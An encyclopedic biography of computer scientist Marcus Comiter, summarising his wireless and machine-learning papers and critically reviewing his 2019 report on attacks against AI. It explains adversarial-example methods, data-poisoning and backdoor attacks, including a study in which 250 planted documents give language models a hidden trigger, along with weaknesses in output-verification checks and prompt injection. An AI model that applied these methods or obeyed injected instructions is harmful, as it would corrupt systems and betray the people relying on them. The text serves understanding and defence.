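# Marcus Comiter: Harvard computer scientist and author of "Attacking Artificial Intelligence"

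## Education, career and the move into policy

Marcus Comiter is a Harvard-trained computer scientist who has worked on machine learning, wireless networks and security. Outside computer science, he is known mostly for one policy paper, *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote as a doctoral candidate. The Belfer Center, a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, published it in August 2019. His central claim is that an adversary can make an AI system malfunction without finding a bug in its code, because the weakness lies in how these systems learn. He concludes that regulators should require safeguards wherever the stakes are high.

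Comiter's contribution was to explain these attacks, which others had discovered, to people who write rules and buy systems. His first two footnotes cite technical papers from 2018 and 2014, and he describes the problem as the business of "a tiny subfield of yet another subfield of computer science". In Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (8 September 2019), Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called Comiter's work "a pretty decent report" and had one quibble, over the term "AI attack". He said that people in cybersecurity speak of adversarial learning, and that anyone who looked up Comiter's phrase would find nothing. The complaint is fair, though an official new to the field probably wouldn't have known to look up either term.

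Comiter's technical papers and his policy writing rest on the same few ideas. Machine learning gets a computer to do a task by showing it examples instead of spelling out rules. The examples are called training data. For a program that must recognise stop signs, they are hundreds or thousands of pictures of stop signs. A learning algorithm goes through them repeatedly, adjusting a large set of numbers until the program's answers are mostly right. The resulting file of numbers is the model. In the web edition of the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Comiter explains that the model holds patterns, such as large areas of red or the shapes of the letters S, T, O and P, and that in many if not most applications it has no source of knowledge besides the training data. Running the finished model on a new picture to get an answer is called inference. Training a large model takes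 so much data and computing power that it normally happens in a data centre. Inference takes far less, so it can happen on an edge device, which is a phone, vehicle, drone or sensor that runs a model itself instead of sending data to a data centre. This suits a drone that may lose its connection, but it also means that the model is sometimes held or run by people its owner has no reason to trust.

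### Harvard, Intel and US Ignite

The fullest account of Comiter's early career is the "About the Author" page of the 2019 report, which gives no years for his studies or research. According to that page, he earned a bachelor's degree (A.B.) from Harvard, magna cum laude with highest honors in computer science and statistics, and by August 2019 was a Ph.D. candidate in computer science there. His research interests were machine learning, security, and computer and wireless networking, including 5G. The earliest papers listed in a bibliography of computer-science publications, *Marcus Z. Comiter*, are from 2015, four years before the policy paper that made his name. One is on fluctuating wireless links and the other is on classifying emotions.

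He had also worked outside the university. At Intel Research Labs he was in the Security and Microarchitecture groups (microarchitecture is the internal design by which a processor carries out its instructions), and his work there led to a patent. He was a fellow at US Ignite, a nonprofit organisation in Washington that promotes applications for next-generation networks. At Harvard he helped design the university's first courses in four subjects:

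- blockchain and cryptocurrencies
- 5G wireless networking
- software-defined networking, in which central software controls how a network directs its traffic
- the Internet of Things, the name for everyday objects with sensors and a network connection

"Helped design" is the page's own wording, and it stops short of saying that he taught them.

Author pages like this one are self-descriptions, and this one lacks the details a reader would need to check some of its claims. It omits the patent's number and subject, the title of the paper that won him a best paper award, and the dates of his time at Intel and US Ignite, except that both came before August 2019. None of the claims is implausible, and they fit the research he was publishing at the time, particularly *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019). *CheckNet* appeared in June 2019, two months before the policy paper, and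 concerns how to check that an outside device has run a model and has not altered the answer.

### The chapter on healthcare devices

Comiter's policy work goes back at least to 2016, when he spoke at the annual conference of the Petrie-Flom Center, Harvard Law School's centre for health law, biotechnology and bioethics. The conference was on big data in health care, and most of the other speakers were legal scholars, with some from medicine, bioethics and government. Comiter shared a panel on the Internet of Things with Dov Greenbaum of Yale School of Medicine, whose talk was titled "Avoiding Regulation in the Medical Internet of Things".

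The organisers illustrated the panel's subject with Fitbit's wristbands and Apple's ResearchKit, a set of tools for running medical studies through phones. Both can give researchers vast stores of measurements of people's bodies. The main American health-privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, but usually not the makers of fitness bands. A patient's heart rate may therefore have much less legal protection on a company's server than in a hospital file.

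Cohen, Fernandez Lynch and colleagues (2018) collected the conference papers in *Big Data, Health Law, and Bioethics*, a Cambridge University Press volume. A library catalogue record lists Comiter as the only author of the tenth chapter, *Data Policy for Internet of Things Healthcare Devices* (2018), which went online on 26 February 2018. He had used the same title for his talk, and the subtitle gives the aim as "Aligning Patient, Industry, and Privacy Goals in the Age of Big Data".

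Comiter's chapter in the volume by Cohen and colleagues begins with the aims of a sound data policy for these devices. People should know what happens to their data, its handling should be transparent, and someone should be accountable for it. The policy should also fit existing laws and norms and protect innovation. He presents these aims alongside two existing statements of principle: the Fair Information Practice Principles, a long-standing code for handling personal records, and the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights that the Obama administration had proposed.

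He proposes an intermediary called a Third-Party Data Auditor. A client hires the auditor, which completes the setup, requests data, presumably from the companies that hold it, analyses what comes back and writes a report. It can also produce aggregate reports covering many cases. The client is most likely the person whose data is at stake, since Comiter counts "economic disenfranchisement" among the scheme's dangers, which makes most sense if ordinary people have to pay. Greenbaum's chapter, which precedes Comiter's, discusses clearinghouses, which would also stand between the individual and the company, alongside the agencies that compile consumer credit records.

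Comiter spends about four of the chapter's fifteen pages on what could go wrong. To address cost, he considers government subsidies and auditors that are free, self-service or able to subsidise themselves. He also discusses technical obstacles and whether auditors could keep up with a growing volume of data. Security is a harder problem, because an auditor that gathers health data for many clients would become an attractive target, and a scheme meant to protect privacy could create a new risk to it. A report is also of little use to a client who cannot understand it, which is presumably why he lists user education among the limitations and citizen education among his recommendations.

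He also recommends certifying auditors, creating a process to regulate them, and mandating access to data. Although auditing would begin as a market service, it would need considerable legal backing, and the plan depends on the data mandates in particular. A company with something to hide has good reason to refuse an auditor's request, so without a legal duty to comply, the auditor would see data only from companies that chose to cooperate.

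The concern in the healthcare chapter is how the holders of data behave, while in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) it is an adversary who sets out to make a system fail. Comiter's approach to policy changed less. In both works he wants outside checks on organisations that would otherwise vouch for themselves, and in both he makes allowance for innovation. His 2019 compliance programme, for example, would be optional for lower-risk private uses of AI.

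Comiter does not explain on his author page why he, a computer scientist with a background in networks and processors, took up policy. The closest he comes is describing his method, which is to draw on the latest computer science to study what new technologies mean for public policy and cybersecurity.

### At the Belfer Center

In August 2019, Comiter was a non-resident fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, which works on both technology and security policy. Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, was its director in 2018. Non-resident fellows can publish through a research centre while based elsewhere, and Comiter was based in another part of Harvard. The affiliation gives a paper more visibility than authority. The front matter of *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* includes the usual notice that the views are the author's alone and that Harvard, the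 Kennedy School and the Belfer Center do not endorse them.

The center's interest in AI predated his paper. Dugas (2018), in *Cyber Security Project Launches Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, traces it to June 2017, when Ben Buchanan, a fellow of the center's Cyber Security Project, published an introduction to machine learning for policymakers. Michael Sulmeyer, who led the project, then started a research initiative on the subject. In February 2018 the project held a panel on machine learning and cybersecurity with speakers from Google, IBM's research center on government and the software company VMware. The speakers urged openness in machine-learning research and software, and discussed how people and machines could work together in national defense. The same month the center co-sponsored a public forum with Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, the research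 agency of the American intelligence services. A research agenda on AI in national defense was to follow.

Comiter's paper suited that setting, although it focused on how attackers could target machine learning, while the initiative, as Dugas describes it, dealt mainly with the technology's effects on cybersecurity and defence. It is not known whether Comiter took part in the initiative. Dugas does not mention him, and Comiter's author page lists him as a fellow of the center but mentions no project.

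### After August 2019

It is also unclear whether Comiter finished his doctorate. The bibliography *Marcus Z. Comiter* has a category for doctoral theses but lists none for him. This is weak evidence, because the same page credits him with "at least" ten papers and so may be incomplete. No thesis title or adviser has come to light. H.T. Kung of Harvard is the natural guess for adviser because he co-wrote *CheckNet* and a later paper with Comiter, but co-authorship doesn't show that he supervised him.

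Comiter co-wrote two publications that appeared after the policy paper. *exBERT* (2020) describes how to give an existing language model the vocabulary of a specialist field. *StitchNet* (Teerapittayanon, Comiter and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for assembling a new model from pieces of old ones. It appeared in January and was included in the proceedings of a machine-learning conference later that year.

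*StitchNet* lists Surat Teerapittayanon, who was at Harvard when he and Comiter wrote *CheckNet*, at the National Nanotechnology Center in Thailand. Comiter still gave "Harvard University" and named no other employer, but his email address was now on the domain Harvard provides for alumni, so he was probably no longer a student. The address does not show that he left with a doctorate, since his A.B. had already made him an alumnus.

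The public record of Comiter's career ends with *StitchNet* in 2023. No biography, event programme or company page found so far lists a post after his Belfer fellowship, and the fellowship's end date is also unknown. He may well have held one, since many computer scientists work for years in companies or government without a public profile.

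## Research on wireless networks and machine learning

Comiter has written at least eleven technical papers. The bibliography *Marcus Z. Comiter* lists ten of them but omits a 2017 journal article. H.T. Kung co-wrote at least eight of the eleven. Much of this research is about making machine learning useful where connections are unreliable and data or computing power is scarce.

In his 2019 biography, Comiter mentions a best paper award but doesn't name the paper. It can't have been *exBERT* or *StitchNet*, which came later. It may not have been a technical paper, since he mentions the award in the same sentence as his publications in computer science and public policy.

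### Predicting when a wireless link will fail

A phone that loses its signal in a tunnel often stays stuck after the signal returns, usually because of TCP, the rules by which most internet connections deliver data reliably. When too many packets (small units of data) go missing, TCP waits before trying again, and repeated failures lengthen the wait. *Taming Wireless Fluctuations by Predictive Queuing Using a Sparse-Coding Link-State Model* (2015) presents SILQ, a system that predicts outages and holds packets back until the link can carry them. Tarsa and Comiter wrote the paper with Michael Crouse, Bradley McDanel and Kung, all then at Harvard.

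SILQ first measures the link. The device sends tiny probe packets, up to 20 every tenth of a second, and the other end reports which ones arrived. The result is a string of ones and zeros.

That string is noisy, so SILQ rewrites it using sparse coding, which approximates each measurement as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary and drops small irregularities that don't fit them. This is written x ≈ Dα, where x is the measured string, the columns of D are the patterns, and α is the list of their weights. In the best configuration, the dictionary held 20 patterns and each measurement could use at most four.

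Tarsa and colleagues learned the dictionary from recordings of real links, choosing D and α to minimise ½‖x − Dα‖² + λ‖α‖₁, where the first term penalises a poor fit and the second penalises heavy use of the patterns. The learned patterns included sudden losses, gradual fades and bursts of successful delivery. They were similar for a drone over farmland and a laptop in an office, and a dictionary learned in one setting worked about as well in another.

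A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then uses the weights to predict outages long enough to lose two data packets in a row, since TCP recovers quickly from losing one. SILQ makes a new prediction every 100 milliseconds. If it predicts an outage, it queues all outgoing data on the device until the prediction changes. SILQ doesn't change TCP or require new hardware on the device. Predicting outages too often wastes time when the device could be sending data, while predicting them too rarely lets TCP time out.

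During a six-minute ride on the Boston subway, SILQ carried data four times as fast as ordinary TCP over a 3G connection. Over five walks through an office building with fire doors and a lift, it doubled the speed on average. The drone test used replayed recordings of links because flying the whole system was impractical. The gain was 22% for receivers near buildings, with little benefit for those in open fields or forest.

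It's less clear how much of this was due to sparse coding. In the office, sparse coding beat a crude rule that held packets whenever the last batch of probes had all gone missing, but by only 15%. For the drone near buildings, the crude rule did worse than ordinary TCP, so the learned patterns mattered more there. The subway test, which produced the headline figure, compared SILQ only with ordinary TCP. Probing at the full rate also used 22% of a one-megabit link, although SILQ can probe less often when the link is steady.

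Comiter's 2015 paper on classifying emotions also uses sparse coding. The bibliography *Marcus Z. Comiter* lists a 2016 paper on clustering, which means sorting unlabelled data into groups.

### Finding a device from its radio signal

Designers of 5G networks planned to use millimetre waves, radio signals at around 28 gigahertz and above. These carry a lot of data but fade quickly, so they have to be sent in narrow beams, and a base station needs a phone's location before it can aim one. In *A Structured Deep Neural Network for Data-Driven Localization* (2017), Comiter, Crouse and Kung proposed finding the phone with a lower-frequency signal first. That signal reaches each of a base station's antennas at a slightly different point in its wave cycle, and the station can use the differences to calculate the angle of arrival, the direction the signal came from. Lines drawn from two stations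 along their measured angles cross at the phone.

Locating a phone from its angles to two stations fails when the phone is on the line between them, because the angles are the same at every point on that line. A neural network trained on such examples tends to predict the midpoint, which minimizes its average error. A third station removes the ambiguity in principle, but an ordinary network does not easily learn to resolve it from noisy or scarce data. Comiter, Crouse and Kung therefore trained a separate small network for each pair of stations and another network to combine what these had learned.

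They tested the method at 30 spots on open grass, moving one base station between three positions to simulate three stations. They trained on one day's measurements and tested on another's. The square root of the median squared error was 0.4 metres, against 0.45 metres for an ordinary network. The advantage was small, and the test was easy because the spots were the same on both days and a lawn has few of the walls and reflections that make indoor location hard.

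The three authors presented the approach that December in *A Data-Driven Approach to Localization for High Frequency Wireless Mobile Networks* (2017). At the same conference, they and six others published *Millimeter-Wave Field Experiments with Many Antenna Configurations for Indoor Multipath Environments* (2017), which is about the high-frequency links themselves.

Noise in the measured angles remained a problem. *Localization Convolutional Neural Networks Using Angle of Arrival Images* (Comiter and Kung, 2018) addressed it by taking many readings. Three receivers each measure the angle, giving a row of three numbers. This is repeated 225 times, and the rows are stacked into a table that is treated as an image. A convolutional neural network, the type commonly used for recognising pictures, can then slide small filters across the table to find patterns among neighbouring values. Because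 the network can draw on many readings together, one bad reading has less effect. A table three columns wide leaves the filters little room, so Comiter and Kung rearranged it into a grid of 27 by 25. Extra readings made no difference when the angles were perfect but reduced the error when they were noisy, as one would expect if the network was averaging out the noise.

To avoid collecting large amounts of field data, Comiter and Kung added artificial noise to accurate angles. The noise makes the lines from the three receivers form a triangle instead of meeting at a point. Comiter and Kung kept only readings whose triangles were small and fairly even. In a simulated area four metres square, with 15 degrees of noise, the error was 0.54 metres. Always guessing the centre would give a median error of about 1.6 metres. The 2017 network's error was about one metre at high noise.

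The comparison favours the newer network, which had 225 rounds of readings while the older one had only one. The device also had to stay still while the receivers took the readings, and the authors filtered the test readings by the same triangle rule, which removed the worst ones. In later work, Shastri, Blandino and colleagues (2025) used measurements of real radio channels in *Algorithm-Supervised Millimeter Wave Indoor Localization using Tiny Neural Networks* and estimated positions to within a metre in 74% of cases.

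### CheckNet and untrusted devices

*CheckNet* is the closest of these papers to the subject of Comiter's policy report. It considers a model owner who runs the model on someone else's device, sending it an input such as a photograph and receiving an answer. The device might return random numbers or an old answer to save computation, or a hostile operator might run the model properly and then change the result. The owner could detect either by running the model again, but that would make using the device pointless.

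An image classifier normally returns one number for each category, and the category with the highest number is its answer. To change the answer, an attacker only has to raise a different number. Comiter and colleagues make this harder with a technique called CrossCheck. In their main tests, which used pictures in ten categories, the device returned 100 numbers instead of ten. The model's owner had secretly drawn 30 sets of ten positions from the 100 and retrained the model's last layer so that each set gave its own classification. The same position might stand for "cat" in one set and "truck" in another. The owner counts each set as a vote, takes the most popular answer, and rejects it if too few sets agree.

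CrossCheck cannot verify that an answer belongs to the picture the owner sent. HashCheck checks this with two functions. One turns the model's output into a 64-bit string by a fixed random rule. The other is a small neural network trained to predict those bits directly from the picture. When the answer comes back, the owner compares the two strings and rejects the answer if too many bits differ. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, this check took about 1% of the computation needed to run the model.

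HashCheck takes little computation because its network is small, but a small network can only roughly predict the large one's answers, so the owner has to tolerate some mismatches. Treating each bit of a random answer as a coin toss, the paper estimates that an owner who allows up to 16 mismatches out of 64 bits would accept a random answer about once in 26,000 tries. Allowing more mismatches lets more honest answers through but also makes cheating easier.

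The paper reports tests of three kinds of cheating on AlexNet and MobileNet, a network designed for phones. It scores detection by AUC, which covers the whole range of settings from lenient to strict. A score of 1 means perfect separation of honest and false answers, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the device does | MobileNet | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Returns random numbers | 0.98 | 0.99 |
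| Changes the result | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Returns the answer to a different picture | 0.88 | 0.87 |

These scores are not the share of attacks caught, which depends on how many honest answers the owner is willing to throw away.

The weak point is the replay attack in the last row. The returned answer is a genuine output of the model, so it passes CrossCheck and only HashCheck can detect it. A hostile operator can also carry out the attack easily, without knowing anything about the secret sets. To have a cat labelled as a truck, the operator can run the model on a picture of a truck and return that output. The theory also has a gap. The proof that limits an attacker's chance of beating CrossCheck assumes that the sets need fewer positions in total than the output contains, but 30 sets of ten need 300 and the tested output had 100.

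CheckNet addresses one form of manipulation that Comiter warns of in the policy report, in which whoever runs the model falsifies its answer. It was not designed for input attacks, in which the device runs the model correctly on an image that has been altered. HashCheck's small network might give a different answer from the fooled model, but the authors did not test this. CheckNet also does not help if an adversary has poisoned the training data, because the owner would be checking answers against a model that was already corrupt. It might catch an operator who tampers with the device's copy of the model, but only by detecting the wrong answers that result.

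CheckNet also does not keep the model secret, since the device holds a full copy. *ShadowNet* (2020) addresses this by disguising a model's weights before the untrusted part of a device computes with them, then restoring the results inside a protected area of the processor. This requires special hardware, which CheckNet was designed to avoid.

### Reusing trained models

Comiter's last two known papers are about adapting existing models with limited resources. One of them, *exBERT* (2020), uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its authors were Wen Tai, Kung, Xin Dong, Comiter and Chang-Fu Kuo, in that order. Tai and Kuo worked at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments drawn from general English. It splits "thalamus", which is not in that vocabulary, into three pieces that mean little by themselves.

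exBERT adds 17,748 entries taken from biomedical text. BERT has never seen them, so the authors attach a small extra module to each of its layers and train only the new parts, leaving the original model frozen. At every layer, a learned weight decides how much to take from the old part and how much from the new.

After 24 hours of training on four graphics processors, exBERT achieved an F1 score of 0.841 at identifying biomedical terms in text, while a version of BERT trained for the same time without exBERT's added vocabulary and modules scored 0.810. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed terms and false positives. The added vocabulary seems to have contributed less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In a smaller experiment, Tai and colleagues got 0.796 with conventional training, 0.829 with the extra modules alone, and 0.838 with both modules and vocabulary.

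*StitchNet*, which Comiter wrote with Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, makes new image classifiers without conventional training. The four researchers cut five existing networks into 48 fragments, each one or more layers long. To see whether two fragments fit, they run a few images through both source networks and compare the first fragment's output, X, with the second's usual input, Y. If the two are similar enough, they calculate the matrix A that best satisfies Y ≈ AX and fold it into the second fragment's weights, so that the two fragments work as one network.

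StitchNet produced 89 networks using 32 pictures of cats and dogs. The best was right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for the best of the five original networks. This comparison favored StitchNet, because the original networks had learned to sort pictures into a thousand categories and had not been adapted to this task. Three of them also reached 95% after ordinary retraining of their last layer, but that required processing more than 320 pictures. The saving in data is therefore a better argument for StitchNet than its ten-point lead in accuracy.

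Teerapittayanon and colleagues imagine people assembling networks from fragments indexed and shared across the internet. The limitation they discuss is the work of searching such a large collection. They don't discuss that someone could tamper with a fragment before sharing it, although Comiter had warned policymakers about corrupted models in 2019.

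## How the 2019 report explains attacks on AI

Comiter defines an AI attack as the deliberate manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. Christo Wilson disliked the term, but in his comment for Boston Global Forum he called the problems "very real" and machine learning "surprisingly brittle and downright dumb".

Comiter sorts AI attacks into two kinds. An input attack, which researchers call evasion, alters the data fed to a finished model. A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, the learning process or the model file, so the model is faulty when its owner starts using it. The attacker may want to cause a crash, slip something past a detector, or set off so many false alarms that the owner switches the system off.

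### Why there is no patch

To explain why machine-learning models can be fooled, Comiter compares them to German analysts in the Second World War. Before D-Day, the Allies set up inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais to suggest an invasion there. The analysts searched aerial photographs for the shapes and markings of tanks, and found them. In his account, machine-learning models also match patterns, and have no concept of a tank or a stop sign to check them against.

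Those patterns are brittle. Training pictures may show stop signs in sun and shade and from many angles, but they can't cover every way someone might deface one. The model also depends entirely on its training data, so an attacker can corrupt the model by corrupting the data. Nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its answers, so its owner may be unable to tell an attack from ordinary poor performance.

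The weakness comes from the method rather than a programmer's mistake, so it can't be patched. Even an accurate model that nobody has tampered with is vulnerable to an input attack. Comiter allows that researchers may one day find a technical fix for part of the problem, but he thinks governments must act before then.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) took much the same view in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy written for NIST, the US standards agency. They note that widely used learning algorithms have no mathematical proof of security, and that theoretical results have begun to show limits on what common defences can achieve. Engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them. Alina Oprea is the Northeastern specialist whom Wilson had offered to introduce in his 2019 comment.

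### Input attacks and the panda

Comiter classifies input attacks by whether a person could notice the change and whether the target is a physical object or a digital file. His examples fill all four combinations:

| | Noticeable | Not noticeable |
|---|---|---|
| Physical object | Stickers on a stop sign | A 3D-printed turtle, subtly patterned, that a model takes for a rifle |
| Digital file | Glasses drawn onto a celebrity's photograph | Tiny changes across a picture of a panda |

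Changes to physical objects usually have to be coarser, because cameras lose fine detail. People can still overlook these changes because they are used to seeing graffiti and wear. Invisible changes suit files that the attacker controls completely, such as a picture uploaded to a social network.

The panda comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They began with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. To it they added a small change, η:

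η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture as a list of numbers, y is the correct label, and θ is the set of numbers the model has learned. J measures how wrong the model is. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, gives the direction in which to nudge each number in the picture to make the model more wrong. Taking the sign keeps only that direction, up or down, and ε sets the size of the nudge. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, the new picture looked the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (Comiter gives the wrong label as "monkey", but a gibbon is an ape.)

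Such small nudges matter because they add up. The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If each of n inputs changes by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. For a picture made of 150,000 numbers, with ε at 0.007, the rise is 1,050 times the average size of a weight, although no single number has changed noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave enough like these simple sums for the same trick to work on them.

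Comiter cites the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues but doesn't use its explanation, which doesn't fit his own account very well. He writes that "we cannot reliably fix what we do not understand", and contrasts opaque neural networks with regression models, which are easier to explain. Opacity makes a model hard to audit, but it isn't why the model is easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues also fooled a logistic regression, a simple model of the kind Comiter calls easier to explain, which they had trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

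An input has to be more than unfamiliar to fool a network. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise added, it still misclassified at least 86% of their attack images. Training on attack images instead cut the error rate from 89.4% to 17.9%. That result covers only one method of attack, and the network was still highly confident when it was wrong, so this training isn't a cure. But it does show that defenders can reduce the damage, even though Comiter calls the weakness unfixable.

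The formula requires access to the model, but Comiter also describes attackers who know less. Someone with only the training data, or similar data, can train a copy of the model and develop an attack on it, which will often work on the original. Someone who can only see the model's outputs can learn from those. In his hardest case, the attacker knows nothing and works by trial and error, for instance by uploading altered versions of a banned picture until one stays up. But whether the picture stays up is also an output of the model, so this is the previous case with less information. Vassilev and colleagues group both under "black-box" attacks and consider these the most practical kind, since they need only the access that any user has.

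### The stop sign

Comiter's report opens with a terrorist who needs only "electrical tape and a good pair of walking shoes". He writes that a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a self-driving car classify it as a green light, and that $1.50 worth of tape could bring a city's traffic to a halt. He repeats the green light example throughout the report and cites *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) as his source for the tape attack.

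In the study, the model classified the altered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", not as a green light. It could not have output "green light", because the researchers had trained it only on 17 common American road signs. A car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit might also fail to stop, so the danger Comiter describes still applies.

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. An image-recognition model labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45", as they intended, every time, though sometimes only narrowly. At one position it gave the speed limit a probability of 39% and "stop" 30%. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone from a car approaching at up to 20 miles an hour, and the model gave the same label in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A different design, made to look like graffiti, produced the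 intended label from only two-thirds of the positions.

Eykholt and colleagues had built the model and had full access to it. They used a computer to work out a sticker pattern for that particular model, so the attack depended on access and calculation, and a terrorist with a roll of tape would have neither. The researchers also cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame. With looser, partly random cropping, the share of pictures the model read as "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70%, although it still read 90% as something other than "stop".

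A self-driving car must first use an object detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a separate group found that these stickers did not fool the best detectors of the time. Eykholt and colleagues reply that an improved version of their method did fool one. Neither result involved a complete car, which also has maps and other sensors and compares many frames before acting. The evidence in 2019 showed that marks on a real object could reliably fool a known image classifier. It was much too weak to support Comiter's claim that the danger was "serious, widespread, and already here".

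### Three ways to poison a model

The most direct way to attack an AI system is through its training data. Comiter gives the example of a face-recognition lock that should admit Alice and reject Bob. If someone replaces some of the pictures labelled "Alice" with pictures of Bob, the lock learns to let Bob in. An adversary doesn't always have to break into a computer to corrupt the data. If an army trains its models on observations of enemy behaviour, the enemy can behave misleadingly while being observed, and the army will record false data.

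Attackers can also corrupt a model through its learning algorithm. Comiter's example is federated learning, in which phones or other devices each train a small model on their owner's data and send only the result to a central server, which combines the results. This protects privacy, but it lets a dishonest participant send a result designed to corrupt the combined model.

The last is the finished model file, which an intruder can alter or replace like any other file. Carefully checking the training data does not protect against this. Vassilev and colleagues classify the same attacks differently, counting dishonest contributions to federated learning as model poisoning.

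An attacker can use any of these methods to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Comiter warned that poisoned data would be hard to find in datasets of millions of examples, many of them from public sources. He couldn't say how much poisoned data an attacker would need. A natural guess is that a bigger dataset would dilute it.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which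 a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, and it had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. These results strengthen Comiter's warning about public data. As developers collect more of it, an attacker has more places to plant documents but needs hardly any more of them.

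It's less clear how dangerous these backdoors would be in practice. Gibberish is a nuisance, and more elaborate behaviour may take more examples to teach. Another backdoor made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text gradually weakened it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted early would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release.

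### Who is exposed, and who might benefit

Comiter names five areas that need attention most urgently:

- **Content filters.** The targets are digital, so changes can be invisible, and a picture that gets through sets off no alarm.
- **The military.** An enemy can capture a drone with its model on board, a more hostile version of the untrusted devices in *CheckNet*. Shared datasets mean that one breach could expose many systems.
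- **Law enforcement.** Small police departments buy ready-made systems and have little power to demand better security.
- **Commercial systems that replace people.** These include self-driving cars and airport identity checks. If many companies rely on one supplier's model, an attack that beats it beats them all.
- **Civil society.** Here Comiter's concern is with people whom governments watch using AI.

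Attacks on AI can also protect people from surveillance. Printed glasses that could hide a kidnapper from the police could also hide a Uighur in Xinjiang from the Chinese state's face-recognition cameras. Comiter compares this use to Tor and VPNs, which help people get around surveillance and censorship, and he wants human rights groups to teach people about it. He also sees it as a reason to hesitate before publishing defences, because a defence that protects an American company might also help an oppressive government.

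Comiter is too confident about the glasses, which he calls "universally successful" at degrading face recognition. Eykholt and colleagues note that an earlier demonstration with such glasses took place where lighting, distance and head angle varied little. These conditions vary far more with street cameras. Someone who wrongly trusts the glasses could end up in detention, and the glasses may attract attention.

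### Attack as a weapon

Comiter also suggests that the United States consider using AI attacks as a weapon. China and other rivals were investing in military AI, and he compares attacking those systems to jamming radar. The usual objection to hoarding cyber weapons is that they leak. The National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could use EternalBlue, a tool that exploited the flaw. The tool leaked, and others used it in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. If the agency had reported the flaw earlier, Microsoft could have patched it sooner.

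Comiter argues that this choice between reporting a vulnerability and exploiting it does not arise with AI. Everyone already knows that AI systems are vulnerable and nobody has a patch, so keeping quiet leaves no one less safe. Adversaries will also use such attacks whatever the United States does. He makes an exception for an attack too sophisticated for an adversary to devise alone. A leak of that attack would matter, at least if America or its allies used a similar system.

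The argument is flawed because a general weakness is different from a particular attack. Everyone may know that image classifiers are easy to fool, but a drone's operator doesn't know which pattern fools that drone. Once told, the operator could retrain the model, add another sensor, put a person in charge of the decision or ground the drone. None of these is a patch in Comiter's sense, but all of them reduce the harm, and his own compliance programme relies on such measures. The argument applies even less well to poisoning, because an owner who learns of a backdoor can retrain the model on clean data. Souly and colleagues made a related case for publishing their results, arguing that the attacker has to plant the poison first and the defender can inspect the data afterwards.

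Comiter's exception may also be wider than he suggests. Goodfellow and colleagues report that the same altered picture often fools models with different designs and training data. A weapon built against a Chinese system could therefore work against an American one, even if the two don't look especially similar.

Comiter undercuts the argument when he says offensive work would be useful partly because the military would learn to harden its own systems by attacking them. If knowing about an attack helps the American military defend itself, it would help other operators too, and the choice between telling them and keeping quiet remains.

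### Instructions hidden in text

The two kinds of attack that Comiter described are still central to the field. Vassilev and colleagues use both evasion and poisoning as main categories, and like him they sort attackers by what they know. But they add a third category for predictive systems, privacy attacks, in which someone queries a model to learn what was in its training data or to copy the model itself. Comiter had written a book chapter on the privacy of health data, but his report treats stolen data mostly as a means to a later attack. His definition of an attack requires a malfunction, so it doesn't cover a model that reveals a patient's record while working correctly.

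The report's larger omission is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a language model instructions in ordinary words. The attacker may type them in directly, or leave them in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. An assistant asked to summarise a message might then follow instructions contained in it. This can happen because the developer's rules, the user's request and the outside document all reach the model as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish which to follow.

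Prompt injection is literally an input attack, since the attacker manipulates what goes into the model, but Comiter's explanation of why input attacks work doesn't cover it. The panda picture works because the network responds to changes that mean nothing to a person. An injected instruction is plain English, and the model may understand it just as a person would. The model fails by following the instruction, so better comprehension doesn't necessarily make it safer.

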